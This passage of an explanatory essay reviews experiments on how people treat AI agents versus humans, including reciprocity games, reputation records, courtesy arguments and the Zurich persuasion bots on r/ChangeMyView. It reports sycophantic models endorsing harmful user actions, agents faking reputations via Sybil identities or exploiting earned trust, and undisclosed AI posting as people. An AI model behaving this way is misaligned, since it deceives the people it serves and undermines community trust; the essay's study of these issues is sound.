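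Makovi and colleagues offer a possible reason, based on an exploratory analysis of their data. When only rewards were available, players who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if to see whether they could get the same rewards for less. Players who thought their partners were human kept giving about as much as before. The threat of punishment seemed to stop this testing, even though players used only 2% to 4% of their chances to punish. When only rewards were available, players also rewarded supposed humans at 73% of opportunities and supposed machines at 47%. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, where Reddit users who received an award were more likely to write back to an apparent human than to a declared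 bot.

In the public goods experiment, the researchers told some groups that only one or two of the other players were machines, which made these groups more like a real community. They contributed as much as groups who believed that everyone was human. The researchers ran this exploratory test only in the version without rewards or punishments. Still, the result raises the possibility that the penalty is largest when people think everyone else in the group is a machine, which is rarely the case on a forum.

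None of these players could talk to their partners, and today's agents can hold a conversation. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemma games, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Most played with GPT-5.2, a large language model, and knew that their partner was an AI chatbot. The researchers varied when players could chat:

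| Partner | When they could chat | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | never | 49% |
| AI | before the first round of each game | 84% |
| AI | before every round | 85% |
| Human | before every round | 76% |

One conversation at the start of each game was enough to make a difference. The AI cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of the games, with or without chat, so the difference came from the humans. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of the games, and the human defected first in nearly all of those.

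Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the machine penalty disappears once people can communicate. They found no penalty when people could chat, but they can't show that chat removed one, because no pairs of humans played without chat and there is therefore no human figure to compare with the 49%. They also ran the AI conditions with chat in Lancaster and the other two conditions in Birmingham. The two student populations are similar, but in both main comparisons the laboratory changed along with the factor being studied. The AI's eight-point lead over a human partner was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to three points in the last three games.

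In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), players exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds and knew whether it was a human or a machine. They cooperated with agents designed to play fairly about as much as with humans. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that cooperated almost every time, even though those agents could also chat. People may therefore still exploit an agent that is kind whatever they do, even if it can explain itself.

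### Is the penalty a mistake?

Someone who takes 100 points and leaves a machine with nothing may be reasoning soundly. Most players do not believe a program has any welfare they could harm, and in the original trust game nobody was paid for the AI's points. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, who documented the penalty, do not think people need to be fairer to machines or regard discrimination against machines as a serious problem.

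A considerate person could behave this way. Suppose the second player in the trust game values a point for a stranger at half a point for themselves. Returning a human's cooperation is then worth 70 + 35 = 105, more than the 100 from defecting. If nobody receives the machine's points, returning its cooperation is worth only 70, so the same player would cooperate with the human and exploit the machine. To cooperate with the machine, this player would have to be at least 86% sure that a person received its points.

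von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested how much the recipient matters. They ran an online experiment with 1,198 people, most of whom chose repeatedly between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of them better for themselves. The researchers varied what they said about the money that went to a machine partner:

| Partner and recipient of its money | Share of unselfish choices |
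|---|---|
| Human, who keeps it | 30% |
| Machine, with the money going to another participant | 24% |
| Machine, with the money going to its programmer | 24% |
| Machine, which "earns" it | 13% |
| Machine, with the money going to nobody | 9% |
| Machine, with no information given | 14% |

When another participant received the machine's money, people made unselfish choices almost as often as they did with a human partner. This closed nearly three quarters of the gap between a human partner and a machine whose money went to nobody. So most of the penalty in this experiment looks like a reasonable response to whether a person would lose money. The remaining six points are harder to defend, since a selfish choice took just as much from a person as it would have if they had been the partner.

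Most earlier research can't separate these two parts. von Schenk and colleagues reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments and found that 132 didn't include what happened to the machine's earnings. In their own experiment, 42% of the players who weren't given this information later said they believed nobody got the money, compared with 18% of people who read the same instructions without playing. The players may have adopted the belief that made it easier to keep the money. Someone who takes an agent's help on a forum could also conveniently assume that nobody is behind the agent.

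Knowing that someone benefits from an AI's earnings doesn't always make people treat it better, though. In four follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half the participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and second players in the trust game still exploited it, perhaps because an institution seems more remote than another participant. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which an AI made decisions on a person's behalf. People dealing with the AI showed less trust, fairness and cooperation, and everyone ended up worse off, including the person it represented.

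Ignoring an agent can also hurt the rest of the community. Suppose an agent sorts bug reports for an open-source project and asks the people who filed them to confirm that a fix worked. If the fix failed and they ignore the request because it came from "only a bot", the maintainers don't find out, and other users keep running into the bug. The people who filed the reports have some obligation to the project, though none to the agent.

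Harshness can also be a mistake for someone who cares only about their own score. In Anwar and Georgalos's games, two cooperating players got 30 points each per round, and two defecting players got 17 each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 37. The games lasted five rounds on average, so a player who always cooperated with a cooperative partner would get about 150 points. A player who always defected against a partner that cooperates first and then copies the player's last move would get 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in all.

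The AI mostly played roughly this way. Without chat, about 40% of participants still played in a way best described as constant defection, which means they gave up about 30% of what they could have earned. They couldn't have known this at the start, but some seem to have learned it, because the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Experience therefore reduced the harshness here, though it hadn't over the 50 rounds in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' study.

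Some players in these experiments were also too generous to machines, if only the payoffs count. A third of the American second players gave up 30 points, or 60 cents, to return the cooperation of an AI whose points were worth no money to anyone. They may have misunderstood the game, or preferred to follow a rule of returning favours. The gap between how people treat humans and machines doesn't by itself show which of the two groups of players got it wrong, because people can give a machine less than they would give a person and still give it more than the stakes warrant.

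### What the games leave out

In these games, a cooperative move always benefits the other player, but a pull request can take a maintainer more time to check than it saves. A maintainer who rejects such a request isn't exploiting anyone's goodwill. The evidence for harshness is strongest where the machine has clearly helped, for example when a member uses an agent's correct answer and doesn't report that it worked.

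Most of the games also leave out reputation. The partners are anonymous and many meet only once, so a player who exploits a machine doesn't become known for it, and a reliable machine can't build a record. On a forum, people and machines can both earn reputations, though an agent may have to do more to earn the same standing. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023), humans and bots could share with others or punish those who didn't, and other people then decided how much to trust them. Bots gained less trust than humans from the same acts.

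Most of the games also have no audience. A member who takes an agent's help and then mocks it in a public thread might amuse some readers and put off others, including the agent's owner. Members who expect to be judged might behave better than anonymous players do.

Finally, the players in these two-player games could not choose their partners, whereas members of a community can usually choose whose answer to use and whom to ask next. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen when people are free to choose.

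## The view that conduct counts for more than the label

People who can choose their partners can leave one who treats them badly and return to one who treats them well. On this view, the label "AI" therefore matters mostly at the start, before people have seen what an agent does. Undue generosity and harshness both come from first impressions and should fade as people watch the agent behave.

Conduct could come to outweigh the label as a maintainer sees more of a newcomer's work. Suppose a maintainer expects 80% of a newcomer's contributions to be good if the newcomer is human and 50% if it is an agent, and gives this first impression as much weight as ten contributions. A human and an agent then each submit 30 contributions, 27 of them good. The maintainer's estimate becomes (8 + 27)/40, or 87.5%, for the human and (5 + 27)/40, or 80%, for the agent, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage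 points to 7.5. If only three of the 30 had been good, the estimates would have fallen to 27.5% and 20%, well below the first impressions. But this works only if the maintainer can see how each contribution turned out and knows who made it.

### Choosing between people and bots

Jiang and colleagues ran three studies with 975 people, in groups of five "selectors" and ten "candidates". In most groups, five of the candidates were bots run on GPT-4o, a large language model. In each round, a selector received 10 points, asked two candidates one question and read their replies. The selector could then keep the points or invest them in one candidate. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the candidate decided how many to give back. Selectors met a different pair each time and everyone was anonymous, so selectors could learn what candidates were generally like but not whether a particular one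 was reliable.

In the first study, bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the humans in the same groups. Selectors didn't know that bots were playing, and they chose humans in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%. The bots' replies were more than twice as long as the humans', so selectors could have done better by always picking the longer reply, which would have found the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds.

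Selectors did learn from the bots' generosity, but they credited some of it to the humans. By the last round of the first study, selectors expected 13.7 points from human candidates, who returned only 9.7 (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, an earlier report on the first two studies).

In the second study, icons told some of the selectors which candidates were bots. Their choices changed over the ten rounds:

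| | Chose a bot | Chose a human |
|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 36% | 53% |
| Second half of the game | 54% | 39% |

Selectors avoided the bots at first even though they didn't expect lower returns from them. This looks like the machine penalty, and experience reversed it. The icons also reduced selectors' average loss through poor choices from 3.9 points to 2.7, although at the end selectors still underestimated the bots' returns by about two points. A third study, which ran for 18 rounds, found the same reversal. Selectors in that study eventually chose bots more often than humans even without icons, but they also became more inclined to keep their points instead of investing them.

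So people did come to give an agent's conduct more weight than its label, but the label helped them learn whose conduct they were seeing. If a community hid its labels to protect agents from prejudice, a good agent might find it harder to earn trust.

All the bots ran on the same model and behaved well, so it was useful for people to learn that bots return more. Agents in a real community have different owners and purposes. A member who has met ten good agents and concludes that agents are reliable will trust the eleventh before it has done anything. Jiang and colleagues' selectors made much the same error when they credited humans with the bots' generosity. Because no bot behaved badly, the studies can't show whether people would withdraw trust from an agent that stopped deserving it. Better evidence on fading generosity comes from a week of diaries by Social.AI users, who tired of their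 followers' flattery.

The selectors also had a selfish reason to get over their bias, since trusting a bot made them money. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, players could earn more in the short run by exploiting the bot, and the penalty remained after 50 rounds. When a machine behaves well, people may learn to rely on it more readily than they learn to return its favours.

### One labelled player in a group of four

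Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested the label's effect in a public goods game, the kind of shared-pool game that Makovi and colleagues used. Their 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three humans and one program. The researchers labelled the program "human" for 114 participants and "AI" for 122. The program followed one of three rules, which participants didn't know: give everything, match the group's average from the previous round, or give nothing.

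Each player received 100 tokens per round, and the researchers multiplied the pool by 1.5 before splitting it equally, so a contributed token returned only 0.375 to the person who gave it. If everyone gave everything, each would finish the round with 150 tokens instead of 100. Suppose that the three humans give 40 tokens each and that the group's average in the previous round was also 40:

| The program's rule | It gives | Pool | Each player's share | Each human finishes with |
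|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give everything | 100 | 220 | 82.5 | 142.5 |
| Match the average | 40 | 160 | 60 | 120 |
| Give nothing | 0 | 120 | 45 | 105 |

In the first row, a human who gave nothing instead of 40 tokens would finish with 167.5, a gain of 25, and each of the other players would lose 15.

Contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and declined to about 30 to 40 under either label, although Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that people would give less when the fourth player was labeled an AI. The estimated difference was 0.4 fewer tokens in the AI groups, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. Participants then played a single prisoner's dilemma with a member of their group, and their willingness to cooperate didn't differ detectably by label either.

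Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, because an experiment that is too small will also fail to find one. The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen limit. They set the limit at 5 tokens, and the data ruled out an effect of that size in either direction. They had not preregistered the test by publicly committing to it before collecting the data, so in principle they could have picked a limit to suit the result, but any limit above 3.75 tokens would have given the same answer. Whether 5 tokens is a small amount is more debatable, since it is 5% of what players received but about 12% of the median contribution of 41. The analysis also treats players in the same group as independent, although they were reacting to one another, so the true margin of error is probably somewhat wider.

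Another weakness is that 44 participants, or 18.6%, said afterwards that they had doubted whether the group was as described. A person who suspects the "human" is a program can't tell us much about the effect of a human label. When the researchers excluded these participants, they still found no significant effect, but the estimate was less precise.

The most serious limit is that players saw only the group's total and their own earnings. They couldn't tell a program that gave nothing from a stingy human, so they couldn't reward or resent the AI for what it did. Accordingly, the program's rule made no clear difference to contributions, which is a difficulty for the view that conduct counts most. Each extra token the others gave in the previous round predicted 0.14 tokens more from a player, and each extra token the player gave predicted 0.28 more. If the first figure refers to the others'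 average, then replacing a program that gives nothing with one that gives everything would raise a player's next contribution by only about 5 tokens. The regression also holds constant the group's earlier giving, the main way the program could have influenced anyone.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim that people follow the group's behaviour and don't give up on a shared effort because one member is a machine. This fits the exploratory result from Makovi and colleagues, who found no penalty in groups with only one or two supposed machines. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that contributions to online communities are often just as hard to trace. That may be true of votes or page views, but a forum reply or a pull request has an account name on it, and members can respond to that account directly.

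### Human and AI labels on the same code

Code review is closer to that situation, because the reviewer can inspect a particular piece of work. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. They varied whether the revision was labeled as human or AI work and whether the code was simple or complex. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex.

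The conduct view predicts the result about labels, though that result doesn't prove that labels have no effect. The result about complexity fits the view less well. The work contained faults, but people can respond to the quality of work only if they can judge it. A maintainer who has approved 30 complicated changes from an agent may believe that it has an excellent record even though several of the changes were wrong.

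Other studies have found some effects of labels. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In one, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. In the other, 28 students checked and repaired code differently when they knew that a language model had written it. In the paper's own survey, 64.9% of reviewers said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. If they were still unsure at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change and 19.4% a human one.

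Reviewers may believe they are stricter with AI than they are in practice. The survey and the experiment by Singh and colleagues also concern different decisions. A reviewer can judge a single revision from the code alone, but accepting a whole pull request also means deciding who will maintain it. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29.3% of Rahman and colleagues' respondents when the author was an AI and for 14.6% when it was human. For these reviewers, the label is partly a clue about who is accountable for the code, which they can't learn from its quality.

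### Records that someone can fake or abandon

The main objection to this view is that a record of good conduct protects a community only if it is hard to fake, hard to abandon and tied to someone who can be held responsible. If people respond mainly to conduct, anyone who wants their trust has a reason to fake such a record. None of the experiments tested this objection, because the researchers controlled who was a bot and no player could buy a better history or start again under a new name.

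People can fake a track record without AI. Openwall's *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (2024) relayed maintainers' reports of accounts that commented on or approved long-closed pull requests, which could make the accounts look like contributors to those projects. Software makes faking a record cheaper. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for public registries in which AI agents collect ratings, and finds that one feedback record is enough to fabricate an agent's reputation. That record costs between about a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, the Sybil attack, in which one agent registers many identities that vouch for one another to appear to have many satisfied partners.

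A genuine record can also be weak evidence that an agent deserves trust. The account named Kai Gritun dates from 1 February 2026, and according to Apostol its 103 pull requests went to 95 different repositories. That is barely more than one each, so few projects can have seen how it behaved over time. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the account's email to Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB. The agent did introduce itself there as an autonomous AI agent, and it cited at least six merged pull requests at another project. Those might be some evidence that it could write code, but not that anyone should give it more access.

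Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the problem of abandonment. An agent with a good reputation can keep behaving honestly, or it can exploit the trust it has built up and start again from a worse position. In simplified form, let V be the future value of keeping the record, V₀ the value of starting again, k the direct cost of doing so, and g the one-off gain from misconduct. Misconduct pays when

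g > V − V₀ + k

Suppose a record is worth $2,000 to an agent's owner, a new account is worth $500, and setting one up costs $50. The owner then profits from misconduct only if it brings in more than $1,550. If the owner can rebuild the record so quickly that a new account is worth $1,900, and setting it up costs $10, the threshold falls to $110. A better reputation doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. It makes the record more valuable, but it also attracts more valuable work, which increases the possible gain from misconduct. For example, a project that lets a trusted account publish releases increases both.

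One defence is to make new accounts earn trust slowly, which lowers V₀. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this as an inherent social drawback of easily created pseudonyms, because every newcomer has to "pay their dues". In an open-source project, much of that burden would fall on honest beginners, the people Cro's "contributor poker" is meant to encourage. Agents may find it easier to wait, since they can send small, harmless fixes for months without getting bored.

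Even if nobody abandons an account, its behaviour may change. A person can change too, but an agent's owner can replace the model behind an account overnight and keep the name and history. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address replaced code or agents whose behaviour changes. After such a replacement, the 27 good contributions out of 30 in the earlier calculation would be weak evidence about the next one, and the maintainer should return to something near the first impression.

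*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists such model swapping as a threat, along with owners who deny responsibility for what their agents did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying each agent's identity to a verified person or organisation that is responsible for it. The consequences of misconduct would then follow the owner to the next account, so V₀ would fall and k would rise, even if creating the account still cost almost nothing.

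## The view that people should stay courteous and withhold trust

Since an account's good record can be faked or abandoned, a community may want a way of treating agents that doesn't depend on judging each one correctly. One proposal is for members to be courteous to every account but check what it tells them, however pleasant it has been. For example, a maintainer might test an agent's patch and then close the request with "Thanks, but this fails on Windows." An account can still earn trust through reliable work and an owner who answers for mistakes.

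The advice to check an agent's work makes sense because the agent can write a polite message whatever state the work is in. The advice to be courteous needs more defence, because it isn't obvious who benefits when someone is polite to a program. Many people are polite anyway. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* cites an informal online survey by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, in which nearly half of respondents said they were often polite to the chatbot and about 16% said they just gave orders.

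### From Kant's dog to the chatbot

The oldest argument for courtesy to machines began as an argument about animals. Immanuel Kant thought people have no direct duties to animals, because animals cannot reason. But he told his students that a man who has his dog shot when it is too old to work damages his own kindness, which he owes to other people. He pointed to William Hogarth's engravings of a boy who torments animals and grows up to commit murder. In 2012 Kate Darling, who studies law and robots, extended the argument to social robots and suggested that the law might protect them for the sake of the people who would otherwise abuse them.

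In Scientific American, Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist at MIT, similarly calls politeness to AI chatbots a sign of respect for oneself. She worries that people who get used to crass and dictatorial language with machines will start using it with one another.

The comparison with animals is weak in one respect, because someone who types "wrong, redo it" to a coding agent has no suffering to ignore. A person who hurts a dog has to ignore its pain, and Kant thought this is what blunts their sympathy. The argument therefore fits best when a person enjoys making a machine display distress, and has little force when someone merely leaves out "please".

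Another argument for courtesy is that onlookers may copy how others treat AI. Beginners who read a project's public threads could learn contempt or courtesy from them. Autumn Edwards, a communication researcher at Western Michigan University, told Scientific American that dealings with AI will shape social norms, and that people could get used to communicating in commands or could bring the best of human conversation to machines. Onlookers do seem to notice when someone mistreats a machine. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), parents rated aggressive behaviour toward devices 5.43 on average for mistreatment, compared with 2.56 for neutral behaviour, and felt more sympathy for the device (4.30 compared with 2.93). But people who see something as mistreatment may be less likely to copy it, so these ratings don't show that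 onlookers pick up the habit. Yasseri and colleagues add that a habit becomes a social norm only when people share the expectation and repeatedly reinforce it, and that nobody has yet followed this process over time.

Some people also think AI systems might have interests of their own. In 2024 the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argued that some AI systems had a realistic chance of being conscious in the near future, and that companies should prepare for it. The AI company Anthropic has let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as an easy precaution in case the models' welfare matters. A small chance of harm can justify a precaution that takes seconds. It is much less clear that polite wording is the right precaution, because nobody knows whether an insult would harm such a system or a compliment would benefit it.

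### Does rudeness spread to people?

Kant's argument makes a claim about cause and effect, so experiments can test it. The most direct test comes from Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, who recruited American employees with supervisory duties. Participants used ChatGPT to draft a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, and then to think through an ethical dilemma about the same company. The researchers randomly assigned them to praise ChatGPT's answers, blame it and tell it to be ashamed, express anger, or stay neutral. Afterwards, each participant wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had admitted forgetting a critical test on a new product. Two raters who didn't know the assignments scored the emails from 1 to 5:

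| | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

The gap in negative emotion is roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, although even the blamers' emails were only mildly hostile. But Bernays and colleagues don't report a difference between the blamers and the neutral group, so the gap may exist because blaming a machine made people harsher or because praising it made them gentler. They also report no such effect for people who had expressed anger, although anger should spread too if rudeness in general does.

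The blamers had shamed ChatGPT for poor work, as instructed, and a few minutes later they had to email a fictional employee who had also done poor work. They may have just kept the same tone. An email written within the hour can't show that a habit has formed.

Some parents have similarly complained that children who barked commands at voice assistants like Siri and Alexa were becoming less respectful, and in 2018 Google introduced a "Pretty Please" feature to encourage children to ask politely. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether children carry a way of speaking from a machine to a person. An on-screen agent taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" to speed it up whenever it began to talk very slowly. The children then talked to other partners who also slowed down but never mentioned the word.

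| Partner | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second on-screen agent | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Their parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Their parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The word spread easily, but the children were choosy about whom they used it with. They said it matter-of-factly to the agents. With their parents, most turned it into a game, and several parents called it an inside joke. With the researcher, they mostly waited while she dragged out her question, and some grinned at their parents.

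This should somewhat reassure anyone who fears that children can't tell a device from a stranger who deserves manners. But "bungo" is not a rude word, and the study had no control group and lasted one session. The children also always spoke with the parent before the researcher, and the figures for home come from parents' reports. Hiniker told GeekWire that assistants might still influence children's habits in subtle ways. Still, the result shows that people can pick up a phrase from a machine and judge whom to use it with, and an adult who is curt with an agent may be just as selective.

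### Machines that seem to feel

A machine's design may also change how people treat one another, even if nobody is rude to the machine. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, ran five main experiments in which participants only watched or read about an AI. In the first, 195 people watched a video of the same humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were then more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing factory meals with shakes or housing staff in tiny capsule rooms.

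Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation. When a machine seems to have emotions, people see it as closer to human, and their idea of a human shifts toward the machine. In one experiment, participants placed AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). Those who had read that AI was emotionally skilled placed AI at 41 and the stranger at 78, while those who had read about its emotional limits placed them at 27 and 83.

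Results from four of the experiments look like this:

| What participants did | AI seemed more emotional | AI seemed less emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Supported harsh working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| Saw people as less human (1 to 7), after a robot with ordinary senses | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Saw people as less human (1 to 7), after a robot with X-ray and infrared vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about harsh conditions in its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
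| Gave a bonus to a fund for customer service workers' mental health | 37% | 50% |

The effect reversed when the robot had plainly non-human abilities, presumably because these reminded people that it belonged to a different category. Intelligence alone didn't produce the effect. In the remaining experiment, people who read about an AI therapist scored 3.12 on the measure of seeing others as less human, compared with 2.92 for those who read about a program that diagnoses illness and 2.86 for those who read about one that summarises surveys.

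The differences in the ratings are small, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, and the ratings are self-reports. Participants made real choices about the gift card and the donation, but the bonus was only 25 cents and the card was a lottery prize. The gift card experiment had no neutral group. Half the participants read that AI can't really feel emotions as people do, and this may have raised their opinion of people. All measurements came minutes after a brief exposure, and Kim and McGill claim only that attitudes change "at least transiently".

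These findings complicate the case for courtesy. If being warm to an agent encourages people to see feelings in it, kindness to machines could make people slightly less considerate of one another, the opposite of what Kant's argument implies. Nobody has shown this, since the participants were neither kind nor rude to the machines. But the possibility is a reason not to promote courtesy by appealing to a machine's feelings, as people who believe that AI has interests may be tempted to do. Writing "Thanks, merged" to an agent is safer in this respect than asking how its weekend was.

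An agent's agreeableness can also do harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or harm to others. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. A user could be polite throughout such a conversation and still be affected in this way.

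### When people no longer need to give way

A machine can also weaken reciprocity by making it unnecessary. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) describes an experiment in which 300 people drove small robotic cars over the internet. Pairs of people drove toward each other on a single-lane road for ten rounds and earned more the faster they arrived. A driver who left the road to let the other pass lost time. The best arrangement for the pair was to take turns giving way.

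Some drivers had "autosteering", which swerved both cars at the last moment if neither driver had. The following payoffs are invented, but they have the same structure as the game:

| You | The other driver | Your payoff, driving manually | Your payoff with autosteering |
|---|---|---|---|
| go straight | goes straight | 0 (crash) | 7 |
| go straight | swerves | 10 | 10 |
| swerve | either | 6 | 6 |

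In manual driving, swerving is the better choice if you expect the other driver to go straight. With autosteering, going straight scores higher whatever the other driver does. Taking turns would still give each driver an average of 8 instead of 7, but neither has to give way to avoid a crash.

When drivers could send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", they took turns in 24.7% of rounds with manual driving and in none with autosteering. They also used the messages less with autosteering, in 15.3% of cases instead of 42.3%. Automatic braking, which stopped the cars but let the drivers decide who would give way, had no such effect. Drivers who had it and could send messages took turns in 32% of rounds. A follow-up study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), again found that autosteering shifted people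 toward self-interest.

In an additional experiment, 15 pairs began with autosteering and lost it after five rounds. They did not give way significantly more over the remaining five. Shirado and colleagues take this as a sign that norms recover slowly, but an experiment with 15 pairs could easily miss a partial recovery. The drivers also kept the same partner, so they may just have continued a shared routine. The experiment doesn't show that they would have been less considerate to somebody new.

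This is good evidence about behaviour, with money at stake, but it has little to do with manners, since nobody was rude to the steering system. The closer parallel in an online community is an agent that answers every beginner's question before a member can. Even if members thank the agent each time, they might lose the small exchanges that leave them owing one another favours.

### The dispute over "clanker"

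The argument about habit is liveliest in a dispute over insults. "Clanker", an insult for robots in *Star Wars*, spread widely online in 2025 as an insult for AI systems, and people soon invented others, such as "wireback". When users of the social network Bluesky turned on an agent called Penny, some used these words and others told it to kill itself. Penny's owner said this was practice in being cruel, and that the cruelty would not stay confined to machines.

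People who defend or tolerate the insults reply that a program can't be humiliated, and that people have always sworn at computers and video game characters. Some also distinguish a player who enters a game from a bot that enters a place people made for one another, and consider mockery a fair response to companies that release agents there uninvited. Others find it odd to worry about abuse of software when real people receive death threats online every day.

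None of the experiments above tested slurs. Bernays and colleagues came closest, but their result could reflect a short-lived effect on how people write to others. It doesn't establish that saying "clanker" makes people more contemptuous of their colleagues months later.

But the critics have a case against some of these words even if they are wrong about habit. "Wireback" is a thinly disguised copy of a slur against Mexican migrants, and much of the humour depends on the audience recognising the original. People targeted by the original slur can find that unpleasant to read, whether or not the joke changes whoever tells it. "Clanker" is milder, closer to calling a car a heap of junk, but a member who uses it on a suspected agent may be addressing a person. People who object to the companies can do so more clearly by naming them, and an insult sent to the agent may never reach anyone who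 decided to deploy it.

### What courtesy costs

Polite wording has few drawbacks. Wordier conversations take more computing, so someone might object that politeness wastes energy, but rudeness doesn't solve this. *Full Paper at CHIIR 2026* (Kilian, 2026) summarises a study of 18,000 simulated conversations with a cooking assistant, in which impolite prompts got less information per watt-hour than polite ones. Courtesy may not be the best way to get good work out of a model, though. In the experiment by Bernays and colleagues, raters thought ChatGPT improved its public statement more after praise than after neutral requests (3.70 and 2.84 on a five-point scale), but anger helped nearly as much (3.53).

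Making a considerate effort takes far more time than being polite. Suppose a project receives 20 pull requests from agents each week. Adding a ten-second civil sentence to each reply would take a little over three minutes a week. Writing each agent the half-hour explanation that a promising beginner might get would take ten hours, and giving every agent a second chance could double that.

The arguments for courtesy don't require spending those ten hours. Kant's argument is against cruelty, and a short refusal isn't cruel. Onlookers can learn as much from one good explanation that maintainers link to as from 20 separate ones. Even if an AI system had interests, there would be no particular reason to think a long code review served them.

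Another objection is that people may be unable to separate courtesy from trust. Someone who has exchanged thanks with an agent all week may feel ungracious checking its next patch line by line, and a manipulator could exploit that reluctance. Yasseri and colleagues describe research in which people's impressions of an agent's warmth and competence predicted whether they preferred it, even after accounting for its performance. But that research did not examine the effects of being polite to an agent. Researchers could test these by having some reviewers write a friendly reply before they inspect the code and others afterwards, then counting the faults each group misses.

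A project can set review rules that apply however its reviewers feel about an agent. Yasseri and colleagues point out that trust and reliance often diverge, because people may think well of a system and still decline its advice, or follow it only because procedure requires them to. If a project requires two people to read any change to its login code, a reviewer who has grown fond of an agent still has to find a second reader. Reviewers can also wait until they have inspected the work before writing their thanks.

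Despite these objections, members can easily give every account a civil tone and a brief reason for a refusal, and avoid contempt. This matters because the other party may be human. Edwards notes that companies sometimes hire people to pose as chatbots, and that these workers have described horrific psychological effects from what customers say to them.

Whether to write a long explanation should depend on how likely it is that a person will benefit. In the earlier example of a half-hour reply to a newcomer, the contribution was worth an expected 9 minutes, and the chance that a human newcomer would become a regular was worth another 60. If the maintainer puts the chance that the account belongs to a person at q, the reply is worth 9 + 60q minutes, which exceeds the 30 minutes it takes when q is above 0.35. So a maintainer who sees a 40% chance that the account belongs to a person should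 still write the explanation, even though the account probably belongs to an agent.

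## How well people tell agents from humans, and who pays for the mistakes

A maintainer usually has little besides an account's writing to judge how likely it is to belong to a person. The judgment matters because a person can learn from advice, answer for a mistake, and tell the truth when writing "this happened to me", while an agent can write the same sentence when nothing happened to anyone. Members who mistake an agent for a person may waste effort on it or believe things they shouldn't, but when they mistake a person for an agent, that person is the one harmed.

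### Undisclosed agents on r/ChangeMyView

The best-known case of people failing to recognise agents comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find persuasive. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies there without disclosing that AI had written them. They describe the experiment in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract. Their accounts replied to 1,061 posts, and the researchers analysed 478 after discarding those that had since disappeared from the forum.

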